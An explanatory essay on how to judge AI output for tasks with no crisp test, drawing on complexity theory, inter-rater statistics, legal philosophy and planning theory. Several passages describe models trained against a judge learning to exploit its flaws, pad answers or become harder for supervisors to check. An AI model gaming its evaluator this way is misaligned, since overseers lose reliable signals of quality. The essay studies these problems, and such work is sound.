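# Fuzzy tasks: judging AI work when no test defines a correct answer

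## What it means to check an answer, and what changes when there is no test

A fuzzy task is a task without clear evaluation criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Examples include writing a good essay, advising a government on housing and deciding which experiment to run next. People have long relied on teachers, editors and committees to judge such work. Judging it has become a technical subject because developers now train AI models on these judgements. In place of a test, a judge (a person, a committee or another AI model) decides which of a model's answers are better, and training makes answers of that kind more likely.

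Computer science has a precise account of checking an answer, and it starts from the assumption that a test exists.

### Checking against a rule

The account comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Let x be an instance of a problem and y a proposed solution, which theorists call a certificate. A relation R(x, y), true when y solves x, is an NP relation if it meets two conditions. First, the length of every y that solves x is at most some fixed polynomial (the square, say, or the cube) of the length of x. Second, some program decides whether R(x, y) holds in a number of steps that is also at most a fixed polynomial of the length of x. Some certificate passes this check if x has a solution, and none passes otherwise, even if its author tried to fool the checker. R is a verification predicate, a precise rule that determines, for any task and proposed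 answer, whether the answer is correct.

Subset sum is a standard example. Given a list of numbers and a target, the problem is to find numbers in the list that add up to the target. Suppose the list is {3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2} and the target is 9. Checking the proposed answer {4, 5} only requires confirming that both numbers are in the list and adding them. The answer {3, 4, 2} also passes, since an instance may have several solutions. Without a proposed answer, a blind search may have to try all 2⁶ = 64 subsets. With sixty numbers, the check needs at most 59 additions, but there are 2⁶⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁸, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need 36 years to go through them. A much faster method splits the sixty numbers into two halves, lists the roughly one billion sums that each half can make, and looks for two sums, one from each half, that add up to the target, though this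 still takes far more work than 59 additions.

If we change the target to 13, no subset reaches it. The four smallest numbers total 14, and leaving out even the smallest of them lowers the total to 12. Including the number 12 leaves a gap of 1, which no other number can fill, and 34 is too big. This argument is short, but it depends on these particular numbers. A "yes" in subset sum always has a short certificate, but nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of "no". This difference matters for judging AI work, where the claim is often that a piece of work contains no serious flaw.

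P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. They report that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no (P ≠ NP). Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post from early December, treats the question as still open. Its example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when OpenAI and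 Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such searches must be, then raised it a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Even in complexity theory, then, the belief that finding is harder than checking is well supported but unproven.

### The same definition applied to an essay

Now let x be the instruction "write a good essay on this question", followed by a question about the causes of the French Revolution, and let y be an essay. One part of the definition carries over easily, because an essay is short and a teacher can read it in 15 minutes.

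The rest has no counterpart in judging essays. Nobody has a relation R that sorts essays into good and bad before anyone judges them, so a checking program has nothing to compute. Two teachers may reach different verdicts without either making a mistake like adding 4 and 5 and getting 8. There is also no guarantee against false certificates, so a fluent essay with an empty argument may pass, and a good but unusual one may fail. Essays vary in quality by degrees, so even a yes-or-no verdict requires somebody to choose a pass mark.

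A rule could pass any essay that has at least 800 words, a thesis in the first paragraph and three dated examples. This is a valid verification predicate, and a program could apply most of it in milliseconds, but it defines a different task from writing a good essay, because a bad essay could also pass. A longer rule would come closer to defining a good essay, but it is doubtful that any rule could do so fully. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* argues, with admitted low confidence, that concepts such as cooperation or human values may have no crisp mathematical definition, and that a definition that works in one setting may fail in another. "Good essay" seems to be a concept of the same sort.

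Tasks that can be graded by rules take little effort to grade, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer them. This preference skews what developers know about their own systems. According to *benchmarking real work*, benchmarks such as HCAST, a set of tasks for measuring AI agents' abilities, contain too few fuzzy tasks, so their results may overstate how well AI handles long pieces of work.

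### Hard to check, hard to define, hard to judge

The usual terms for these differences, "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks, come from Jan Leike, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), who wrote about them in November 2024. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) restates his distinction as a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, are at one end. Someone can verify whether the task was done successfully, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as identifying objects in images or working out what a research paper implies, are at the other end, where it is harder to specify what makes an output good.

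A task can be hard to check without being fuzzy. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives the example of whether a computer program eventually halts or runs for ever, which is a precise question with a yes-or-no answer. Producing a program that halts is easy, since one that prints a single word will do, but checking is impossible in general, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Wentworth argues that people who think checking is easier than producing get that intuition from NP problems, whose solutions must be easy to check for the problem to count as NP.

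Critics replied that the difficulty comes from hard cases that nobody has to accept. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches high. If a worker delivers a foot of sand, the customer can check it with any ruler. Only a pile barely over six inches needs precise instruments, and the customer can reject that pile and ask for more sand. Similarly, someone who orders a halting program can reject any program that does not obviously halt, or can require a proof that it halts, which then serves as the certificate.

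Wentworth replied that this remedy fails against an adversary, because a producer looking for ways past the judge will submit work that raises no doubts. The two sides come closest to something testable in software security. Someone who claims that a program has a particular hole can usually prove it by carrying out the attack, but the claim that a program has no holes covers every possible attack. No single demonstration can establish it, just as no single subset shows that 13 is out of reach. The critics seem to be right about a cooperative producer who can make the work clear on request. Their argument weakens as the producer gets better at passing inspection, which training against a judge encourages.

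The questions so far have definite answers. Asking whether a picture of a street contains a bus is different, because nobody has written down a satisfactory rule for what counts as a bus, and there are borderline cases, such as a toy, a minibus or a reflection in a shop window. Still, people can correctly tell at a glance whether an ordinary photograph contains a bus, so Bowkis and colleagues class the task as fuzzy but easy to supervise. They put writing in the same group because they think people can give a reliable training signal for it, but this classification is much more debatable for writing than for the bus.

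Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed and not merely noisy. Adding judges reduces noise but does not correct a flaw they all share. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine will be right about 90 percent of the time. If all nine make the same mistake for the same reason, the majority is no better than any one of them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled. They say the belief lacked supporting evidence. That is a little unfair to the physicists, since every other wave they knew of needed a medium, but the experts did agree and they were wrong. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 helped correct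 the mistake, which consulting more physicists with the same training would not have done. The paper's larger argument, about handing alignment research to AI agents, depends on tasks where such a correction may not come in time.

### Four questions to ask of a judge

In the July 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described supervising AI as a yes-or-no classification problem whose true labels exist but are usually unavailable. The labels might record whether a statement is true, which of two responses is better, or whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Without them, we cannot assess a judge just by counting its mistakes, so we need other methods. We can make most of this assessment by asking four questions, which apply to fiction as well as medical advice.

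One question is how often independent judges agree about the same output, compared with how often they would agree by chance. For example, two teachers mark the same stack of essays without seeing each other's marks, and a third person counts the matches.

The judging advantage is the degree to which an agent can judge outputs of a given quality with less effort or more accurately than it can produce them. A reader who could never write a publishable short story may still be able to pick the better of two in ten minutes. Much of Leike's programme depends on this advantage, and he claims that it holds for alignment research in particular. The experiments in his talk do not settle that claim. When people judged code with the help of a model trained to point out bugs, they did better on average, but the difference could have been noise. In another experiment, people had 45 seconds to judge each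 of a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems. As the model was trained with rewards only for correct answers, people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. These problems have clear correct answers, so the advantage evidently depends on how the producer learned to write as well as on the task.

Validity is how well a verdict tracks what people want it to measure, such as a later outcome. A funding panel's scores are valid to the extent that the projects it ranks highest go on to achieve more than those it ranks lowest. When there is no later outcome to compare against, Leike suggests tampering, which means deliberately adding a flaw to an answer of unknown quality and checking whether the judge prefers the original. The altered version is very probably worse, so the experimenter can label it as the worse of the two without knowing how good either one is.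 He concedes that the results depend heavily on which flaws the experimenter adds, and that it is difficult to make them natural.

The last question is robustness, meaning how well a verdict stays valid when producers select or train outputs to win it. A judge's slight preference for long answers does little harm until a model trained on the judge's votes learns to pad every answer. Bowkis and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which training on human approval removes the errors people notice, so the remaining errors resemble those people miss. A judge's good record on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of how well it will assess work that a model has optimised for that judge.

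### Measuring agreement

Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure, and the statistics are simple enough to show with an invented example. Two editors, Ana and Ben, independently decide whether to accept or reject each of the same 100 summaries of a long technical study.

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 50 | 5 |
| Ana rejects | 5 | 40 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here 90 out of 100. This figure means little unless we know how often the verdicts would match by chance. Each editor accepts 55 percent of the summaries. If they chose at random, both would accept 0.55 × 0.55 of them, about 30 percent, and both would reject 0.45 × 0.45, about 20 percent. The chance baseline is therefore about 50 percent.

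Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are lenient and each rejects only five summaries, but never the same one. They agree on 90 out of 100, as before. But two editors who each accepted 95 percent at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero. When nearly every item gets the same verdict, chance alone produces high agreement. When judges choose the better of two answers and each position is equally likely to win, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance.

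Scores on a scale can instead be compared by correlation, which measures how closely two judges' scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one goes up as the other goes down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If Ana gives four essays 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Ben gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, their correlation is a perfect 1 although they never give an essay the same mark. Ben could replace Ana for ranking the essays but not for deciding who passes, because his marks are two points lower. Weighted kappa falls between counting exact matches and measuring correlation. It gives partial credit for near misses, and in its quadratic form the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the marks.

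None of these numbers measures whether Ana and Ben are right. Suppose neither editor had time to open the study, and both accepted the summaries that read smoothly. Someone then checks every summary against the study and finds that 25 of the 50 they both accepted are accurate, as are 20 of the 40 they both rejected. Because half the summaries in each group are accurate, the editors' shared verdict gives no information about accuracy, even though their kappa is 0.80.

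Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, at least when a right answer exists. When two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30 percent of items, their error rates add up to at least 30 percent, for an average of at least 15 percent. If they agree on every item, their shared error rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

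## When the judge's verdict sets the standard and when it only estimates one

When no rule defines a correct answer, evaluators can treat the judge's verdict as the standard, so that a good essay is one the judge calls good. They can also treat the verdict as an estimate of quality, which can be wrong just as a thermometer reading can. A model that learns during training to get favorable verdicts has learned the task if the verdict sets the standard, but it may have learned only to exploit the judge's mistakes if the verdict is an estimate.

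### A cake, a trial and a series of bets

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure by whether a standard exists apart from the procedure. He was writing about the fair distribution of goods, but the distinction also applies to judging.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard and a procedure that is sure to meet it. In Rawls's example, several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, so he gets the largest share he can by cutting equal slices. Rawls assumes that he can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. Checking an answer to subset sum also fits this description, because the definition determines which answers are correct and adding the numbers always shows whether a given answer is one of them. Rawls thought such cases rare, if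 not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, and whether he did does not depend on the trial. But no rules of evidence lead to the truth every time, so a court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice there is no standard apart from the procedure. Suppose three friends each bring £100 and make a series of fair bets: each bet has an expected gain of zero, everyone bets voluntarily and nobody cheats. If they end the evening with £250, £50 and nothing, that distribution is fair because fair bets produced it, and any other division of the £300 they produced would have been equally fair. Rawls adds that the procedure "must actually be carried out". A thief who took the money from his friends'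 coats could not defend himself by saying that fair bets might have produced the same result.

Fuzzy tasks fall into both groups. A panel that tries to predict which medical projects will lead to a treatment is like a court, since the treatments will work or fail whatever the panel thinks. A client who wants a logo she likes is closer to the gamblers, because her liking it settles whether the designer succeeded. The verdict is therefore the specification in some fuzzy tasks, but not in all of them.

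### What remains difficult when approval is all that counts

Verifying the logo is trivial. Let R(x, y) be true when the client approves logo y for brief x. Anyone can then check a logo by asking her. If the judge is instead an AI model that always gives the same output for the same input, a program can compute R, so R is a verification predicate in the full sense. As with the 800-word rule for essays, people may still not want what R accepts.

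When a judge's verdict sets the standard, the difficulty lies in choosing the judge and the conditions of judging. The client may approve a logo on a screen and dislike it on the side of a van, or her business partner may dislike it from the start. If the designer hid that a competitor uses nearly the same logo, most people would say that her approval does not count. Her verdict cannot settle these questions, because they are about which verdict to use.

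An AI judge's verdict can also change from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI judges often give different scores to the same text on different runs, and that in the worst case the scores are almost arbitrary. Suppose a judge accepts a certain summary on 60 percent of its runs. If the verdict is an estimate, this variation is noise, and averaging over many runs reduces it. But if the verdict is the standard, the summary is neither good nor bad until somebody decides which runs count. The chance of passing is 60 percent on a single run, 73 percent by majority vote of nine independent runs, and 94 percent for someone who can submit the summary three times and needs only one pass.

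### A final ruling can still be wrong

A final verdict can be mistaken, though people often infer from its finality that it cannot be. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticized this inference in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was arguing against the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is, and his main example is a game.

Many competitive games have no official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, "the score is what the scorer says it is" becomes true in the sense that no other statement of the score affects the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk cricket scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has still made a mistake. A right of appeal wouldn't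 remove the problem, because a fallible person would still have to make the final decision.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game it makes no sense to ask whether the scorer is right. In cricket, a player who states the score is applying the scoring rule unofficially, but in scorer's discretion he can only be predicting what the scorer will say.

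This gives us a way to tell whether a judge's verdict on AI work sets the standard or only estimates it. Leike's tampering test, in which an experimenter deliberately adds a flaw to an answer, treats a judge who prefers the damaged version as mistaken. Under scorer's discretion, the test would make no sense, because whatever the judge prefers would be better by definition. Reward models learn to predict judges' verdicts so that developers can train other models on their scores. A second teacher who marks an essay applies the standards that the first teacher was meant to apply, whereas a reward model predicts the first teacher's mark, including any mistake in it. Hart points out that chess players move the bishop diagonally because they treat the rule as a standard, which is why we can predict that they will. If teachers copied their marks from the reward model, its predictions would become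 perfect, but its scores would be the only standard left.

Hart's argument does not require a complete scoring rule, so it can apply to essays as well as to cricket. He says that every rule has a core of settled meaning and an area of "open texture", where the scorer has to make a choice. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses the same point about law. Hart accepts that judges have discretion and even make new rules at the margins, but he denies that this turns adjudication into scorer's discretion. Essay marking has a core too. An essay about the Russian Revolution does not answer a question about the French one, and a teacher who gives it full marks is wrong even if the school allows no appeal. Whether a bold argument with gaps deserves a higher mark than a careful, dull one is much more open.

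David Hume made a similar point about literature in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", reprinted in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*. He compares ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, equal in genius to Milton with thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife, and says we accept the equality of tastes only when two works are close in merit. However, the settled cases may be fewer than they seem. Earlier in the essay, in the edition at Hume Texts Online, he observes that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that this agreement in words hides differences in judgement. For example, two editors who both want "clear" prose may want different things.

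Hart argues that unwritten standards of correct decision exist in law because most judges accept and use them, though no single judge created them. If nearly all judges abandoned a standard, it would cease to exist. This account seems to fit essay marking, where any one teacher can be wrong but the standard depends on teachers in general. It fits badly for medical projects or the luminiferous aether, because every expert can accept the same standard and evidence can still show that they are all wrong.

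### What judges would say with more time

A middle position holds that the standard is the verdict judges would reach with more information, more time and a chance to discuss the work. This view descends from Hume, who thought the standard of taste was the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice. He also appealed to general rules of art, and *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* treats the relation between these two standards as an unresolved problem of interpretation.

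The position is attractive because it explains why Ana and Ben, the editors who accepted smooth summaries without opening the underlying study, were mistaken. They would have changed their verdicts after reading the study. This explanation doesn't assume that a summary can be good independently of anyone's judgement. The position also explains why it helps to give judges more time or better sources.

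But nobody can observe a verdict that no judge has given. Under Rawls's condition that a pure procedure must actually be carried out, a guess about what an ideal panel would say cannot have the authority of a panel that has met. The middle position is still tenable, but it now treats the ideal verdict as an independent standard and actual judges as fallible ways of estimating it, as in a criminal trial. An organisation can get somewhat closer to the ideal by giving a few judges two days with a sample of the work and comparing their verdicts with the usual ten-minute ones. The comparison shows how well the quick verdicts predict the slow ones, but not how far the slow ones are from the ideal.

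The verdict after a discussion may also depend on who speaks first. Suppose five reviewers compare proposals X and Y. Three initially prefer Y and two prefer X. They vote aloud in turn, each giving their own view unless one proposal is already two votes ahead. In that case, they vote for the leading proposal because they assume its supporters have noticed something they missed. If the two who prefer X speak first, X wins 5–0. If two who prefer Y speak first, Y wins 5–0. If they alternate, starting with a supporter of Y, Y wins 3–2. Every reviewer is sincere and follows a fairly sensible rule, yet "the verdict after discussion" could be either proposal. Agreement after discussion is also not much evidence of quality, since the same initial split can lead to a unanimous vote for either proposal.

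A defender could count only verdicts that are the same in every order. The standard would then not rank X and Y, which is tolerable if they are close in merit. It is harder to decide how much information the ideal judges should have. A fully informed judge of advice on housing would know whether rents later fell. Her verdict would be correct because of what happened to rents, so that outcome would be the standard and the judge would add nothing. Fiction has no such hidden outcome, but more study can make a reader a worse judge of it, just as someone who has spent two days analysing a joke is a poor judge of whether it is funny.

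### Programs whose right output nobody knows

Software engineers met a version of this problem decades ago. Testers usually check a program by comparing its output with the correct one, which they get from a source they call an oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no oracle, or none that anyone could use with reasonable effort, since people often write a program to find an answer they don't know.

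Suppose a program reports that the billionth prime number is 22,801,763,489, and the tester has no table to look it up in. The question is crisp because its standard is precise, but the answer is impractical to check. Weyuker proposed several partial checks, which would work here as follows.

The tester can run the program on simple inputs for which she knows the answer. The tenth prime is 29 and the hundredth is 541, so a program that counts 1 as a prime will fail these tests. She can also check whether the output is plausible. A standard approximation puts the billionth prime near 22.8 billion, so an answer of 3 billion must be wrong. Any even answer must be wrong too. Another programmer can write a second program for the same task, and the tester can compare the two outputs. Weyuker calls this second program a pseudo-oracle.

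All three checks are better at exposing wrong answers than at confirming right ones. A program that skips one prime above ten billion will pass the simple cases and return a plausible prime. The second program will probably catch that error, unless both programmers copied the same faulty routine. Then the programs will agree on a wrong answer, as judges with a shared flaw do.

Similar checks work for fuzzy tasks without anyone having to define a good answer. An editor can look for invented quotations or contradictions in a policy report, test the AI system on an old question whose outcome is known, or commission a second report and study where the two differ. The last check is weaker here than it is for primes, because two reports that recommend different policies may both be reasonable, while two programs that return different primes cannot both be correct.

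### When several ratings are defensible

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases in which a rater may consider more than one rating correct or reasonable. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces it to ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to show what the speaker meant, and to vague concepts such as "stereotype". More context can remove an ambiguity, but it may not help with a vague concept.

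When items can have more than one acceptable answer, disagreement between judges is weaker evidence that either of them is wrong. If two judges disagree on 30 percent of items and all of those items permit either answer, both judges may have an error rate of zero.

It also distorts the usual way of choosing an AI judge, which is to ask people and several AI models for one rating per item and pick the model whose ratings best match people's. The following example adapts one from the first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Ten people decide whether an online comment is rude. Four think only "yes" is reasonable, five think only "no" is, and one thinks both are. Two AI judges, Z and W, each rate the comment ten times. When only one answer is allowed, the person who finds both reasonable chooses "no", while the AI judges choose "yes" whenever they find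 both reasonable.

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | Forced to choose: "yes" | Forced to choose: "no" | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge Z | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge W | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Z matches people exactly on the forced choices and W does not, so the usual method selects Z. But W agrees with people about which answers are reasonable and differs only in how it breaks ties. Z never rates "yes" as the only reasonable answer, although four of the ten people do. If a website hides any comment for which at least half of the ratings accept "yes", it would hide this one based on ratings from people or W, but leave it up based on Z's.

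When raters must choose "yes" or "no", their answers don't show who would have accepted both, and adding raters doesn't fix this. If four of ten raters choose "yes" and six choose "no", some or all of the six might also accept "yes", so the number who accept it could be anywhere from four to ten. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the underlying views only when the options cover every possible view. Researchers can solve this by letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or by adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible. In simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

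The practical damage from forced choices is less certain. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on 200 online comments, each chosen because between 10 and 50 percent of human raters had called it toxic. Raters had given only one answer per comment, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The usual method selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet under every assumption. If such raters never accepted "toxic", Sonnet was the best choice, because it matched people's decisions about which comments to remove 61 percent of the time, against 6 percent for Mistral Small. If they accepted it 30 percent of the time, Mistral Small matched people's decisions on 84 percent of comments and Sonnet on 55 percent.

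Nobody measured the true figure. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 30 percent is plausible because the two models that agreed best with people had figures of 32 and 44 percent, but that is weak evidence about human raters. The comments were unusually contentious, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary comments.

Even with better rating forms, whoever runs the website still has to choose the cut-off for hiding a comment, which Guerdan and colleagues call a matter of policy. Half of the people in the example accept "yes", so a cut-off of 50 percent hides the comment and one of 60 percent leaves it up.

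## Policy advice and planning problems

Choosing a cut-off for hiding online comments is a small policy decision. Larger ones, such as how a city should reduce street homelessness, are harder to judge because people disagree about the problem as well as the answer, and the results may take years to appear.

In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber published "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They argued that planning problems differ in kind from the "tame" problems of mathematics, chess and much of engineering. They called planning problems "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant rather than immoral. Five of the ten properties they listed for wicked problems bear directly on whether anyone can check a solution.

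### Street homelessness as a wicked problem

Suppose a city counts 500 people sleeping outdoors on one night in November, and the council wants that number to fall.

Rittel and Webber's first property is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because stating the problem commits the planner to a kind of solution. If the problem is that people sleep on pavements, enough shelter beds would solve it, but if the problem is that they have no home, shelter beds leave it unsolved and the city needs flats or rent subsidies. Checking an answer to subset sum starts from an instance that everybody accepts, whereas in planning people dispute what the problem is.

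Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. Someone solving a chess puzzle knows when she has found checkmate, but a planner can always look for a better plan. A planner working on homelessness, for example, can trace it to rents, and rents to wages and building permits. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

Solutions to planning problems are good or bad rather than true or false. Many people are entitled to judge the council's plan, including shopkeepers, taxpayers and the people sleeping outdoors, but none has the authority to set the rule for judging it. A council vote is final but can still be a mistake, like the cricket scorer's ruling.

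There is also no immediate or ultimate test. Say the council pays for 200 rent subsidies, and the next November count is 350. Some of that apparent success is due to 60 people moving to a neighbouring town when the police cleared a park. Over the following years, the subsidies might also push up rents and make other tenants homeless. The consequences have no obvious end, so nobody can add them all up.

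The council could declare that any policy succeeds if it cuts the count by 30 percent, so a drop from 500 to 350 would just pass. Like the 800-word rule for essays, this replaces the problem with one that is easier to check. The police could pass the test by driving people out of the city on the afternoon of the count.

Every attempt to solve a planning problem has consequences, whereas a mathematician can throw away a failed proof. Rittel and Webber pointed out that nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. A city that spends three years building a shelter in the wrong place can't recover the money or the time people spent waiting for it.

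### How planners make parts of a problem checkable

The same year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a different account of such problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973). He listed six features that people had used to define a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it, which is close to a verification predicate. The last is that the basic steps take only a practical amount of computation.

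Simon thought that few real problems had all six. In chess, "best move" has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it in most positions, so chess programs, including those that now beat every human player, choose the move that does best on an approximate measure. He concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that problems mostly become well structured while someone prepares them for a solver.

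His main example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with little more than the family's needs and a budget, which Simon says he will multiply by 1.5 or 2. He then breaks the house into parts and, as he works on each one, thinks of its requirements. When he reaches the heating, for instance, he recalls or looks up that the system must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. If the house has 4,000 square feet of wall and roof, which lose 0.1 BTU per hour per square foot for each degree of difference, the loss is 4,000 × 0.1 × 75, or 30,000 BTU per hour. A 40,000-BTU furnace is therefore large enough, and a 25,000-BTU furnace is too small. The architect can test the furnace this way, but he couldn't have applied the test to "a good house". Simon calls such a problem "well structured in the small" but ill structured in the large.

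Organisations do the same thing with departments. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship in the early twentieth century. The Sea Lords set the speed, range and armour in general terms, and specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signalling each worked on their own part. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. By then their requirements usually conflicted, so they met to agree on the compromises that would harm the ship least.

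Simon acknowledged that a later step may undo an earlier one unnoticed, and that some relevant requirement may never come to mind. The city's homelessness plan could fail in this way. A housing officer finds 200 flats at £9,000 a year each, a total of £1.8 million against a budget of £2 million. A health officer staffs a clinic in the city centre. Both plans pass their own tests, but the cheap flats are an hour from the clinic, so the tenants stop going.

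Rubrics, the written lists of criteria that graders use for medical answers and other work, impose structure in much the same way. Breaking a policy report into parts lets a reader check much of it. The remaining judgements, about which requirements to include and which to give up when they conflict, affect the plan's quality most.

### Whether wickedness is a matter of degree

Later critics have mostly preferred Simon's continuum to a sharp line between wicked and tame. In *Wicked and less wicked problems*, Alford and Head (2017) propose a typology that distinguishes degrees of wickedness. They also argue that "solving" the most wicked problems is an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and that governments should aim for progress. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) concludes from their paper that governments have approached all wicked problems in the same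 way because they regarded them as alike.

Other critics fault the definition. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos call the list of ten properties a hodgepodge that makes either every societal problem wicked or almost none, depending on how one reads it. They also say that Rittel and Webber contrasted planning with a caricature of science, since scientists, too, face problems that are hard to define and test. Their best counterexample is the field experiments on reducing poverty for which Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics. The city could run a similar experiment by offering rent subsidies to 100 of 200 eligible people, chosen by lot, and counting how many in each group have a home two years later. This would test the policy, but only for one of its effects.

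*Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), by the policy scholars Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, rejects the concept outright. They attribute the difficulty to political distance between the people asking the question, and argue that it stays high only when those people are too far apart to accept even partial answers. In a later workshop paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull sort problems into four groups by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how much people agree on norms and values. Questions about homelessness can fall into any of the four.

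| | People largely agree on values | People disagree on values |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is fairly certain | Does the budget cover 200 flats? | Should the police clear a camp beside a school? |
| Knowledge is uncertain | Will rent subsidies keep people housed for three years? | Should the city close shelters to pay for permanent homes? |

Arithmetic answers the question about the budget, and an experiment could largely answer the one about subsidies. More evidence would do little to settle the argument about the camp. The choice between shelters and homes needs both evidence and a political decision, so an AI-written report that presents it as a calculation obscures the political decision. Hoppe and Turnbull similarly warn that powerful people in politics can gain by presenting an open question as settled.

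The concept still has defenders. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* maintains that wicked and tame are types of difficulty, not degrees, but locates the difference in how people perceive and respond to a problem, not in the problem itself. *Wicked Problems* replaces the fixed list of characteristics with a wider range of possible ones. Brian Head, who co-authored the typology, also keeps the term. In *After half a century of ‘wicked’ policy problems* (2022), he argues for managing such problems better instead of trying to solve them directly.

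If wickedness depends on how people respond to a problem, as these defences imply, calling homelessness wicked does not tell an official what she can check. The separate properties of wicked problems are more useful, because she can ask about each one.

Several of these properties apply to ordinary AI tasks. A request for "a strategy for our charity" has no definitive formulation, and its answers can only be better or worse, with no final test of them. It also has no stopping rule, since a user can always ask for another revision.

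The irreversibility of planning problems often does not apply to drafting plans with AI. An official can ask a model for twenty homelessness plans and discard nineteen without harming anyone, because the consequences begin only when the city adopts one. This is not true of AI agents that act on their own, or of tasks where trial and error is unsafe. Having many drafts also makes it more important that the official is hard to mislead, because picking the most convincing of twenty plans selects for whatever convinces her, even if it doesn't make the plan better.

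### Scoring the forecasts inside the advice

An official can check a report's quotations and sums in an afternoon. To judge its recommendation, she has to predict what the policy would do, which is much of the work the adviser had to do. Judging a report is easier than writing one, but this advantage is smallest for the recommendation, which is the part that matters most. Experts also have a poor record at this kind of prediction.

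The psychologist Philip Tetlock documented that record in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average their forecasts were little or no better than giving every outcome the same probability, and simple statistical rules beat them. Experts who drew on many ideas and revised them did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate, so popularity was a bad guide to whom to believe.

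Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, he and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", mostly amateurs, who were consistently more accurate than other participants.

Both projects depended on turning vague opinions into questions with definite answers. For example, "Subsidies should make a real difference" can be scored only once someone restates it as a forecast, such as "If the city funds 200 subsidies, there is a 70 percent chance that next November's count will be below 400." Scoring that forecast still requires the city to fund the subsidies and carry out the count.

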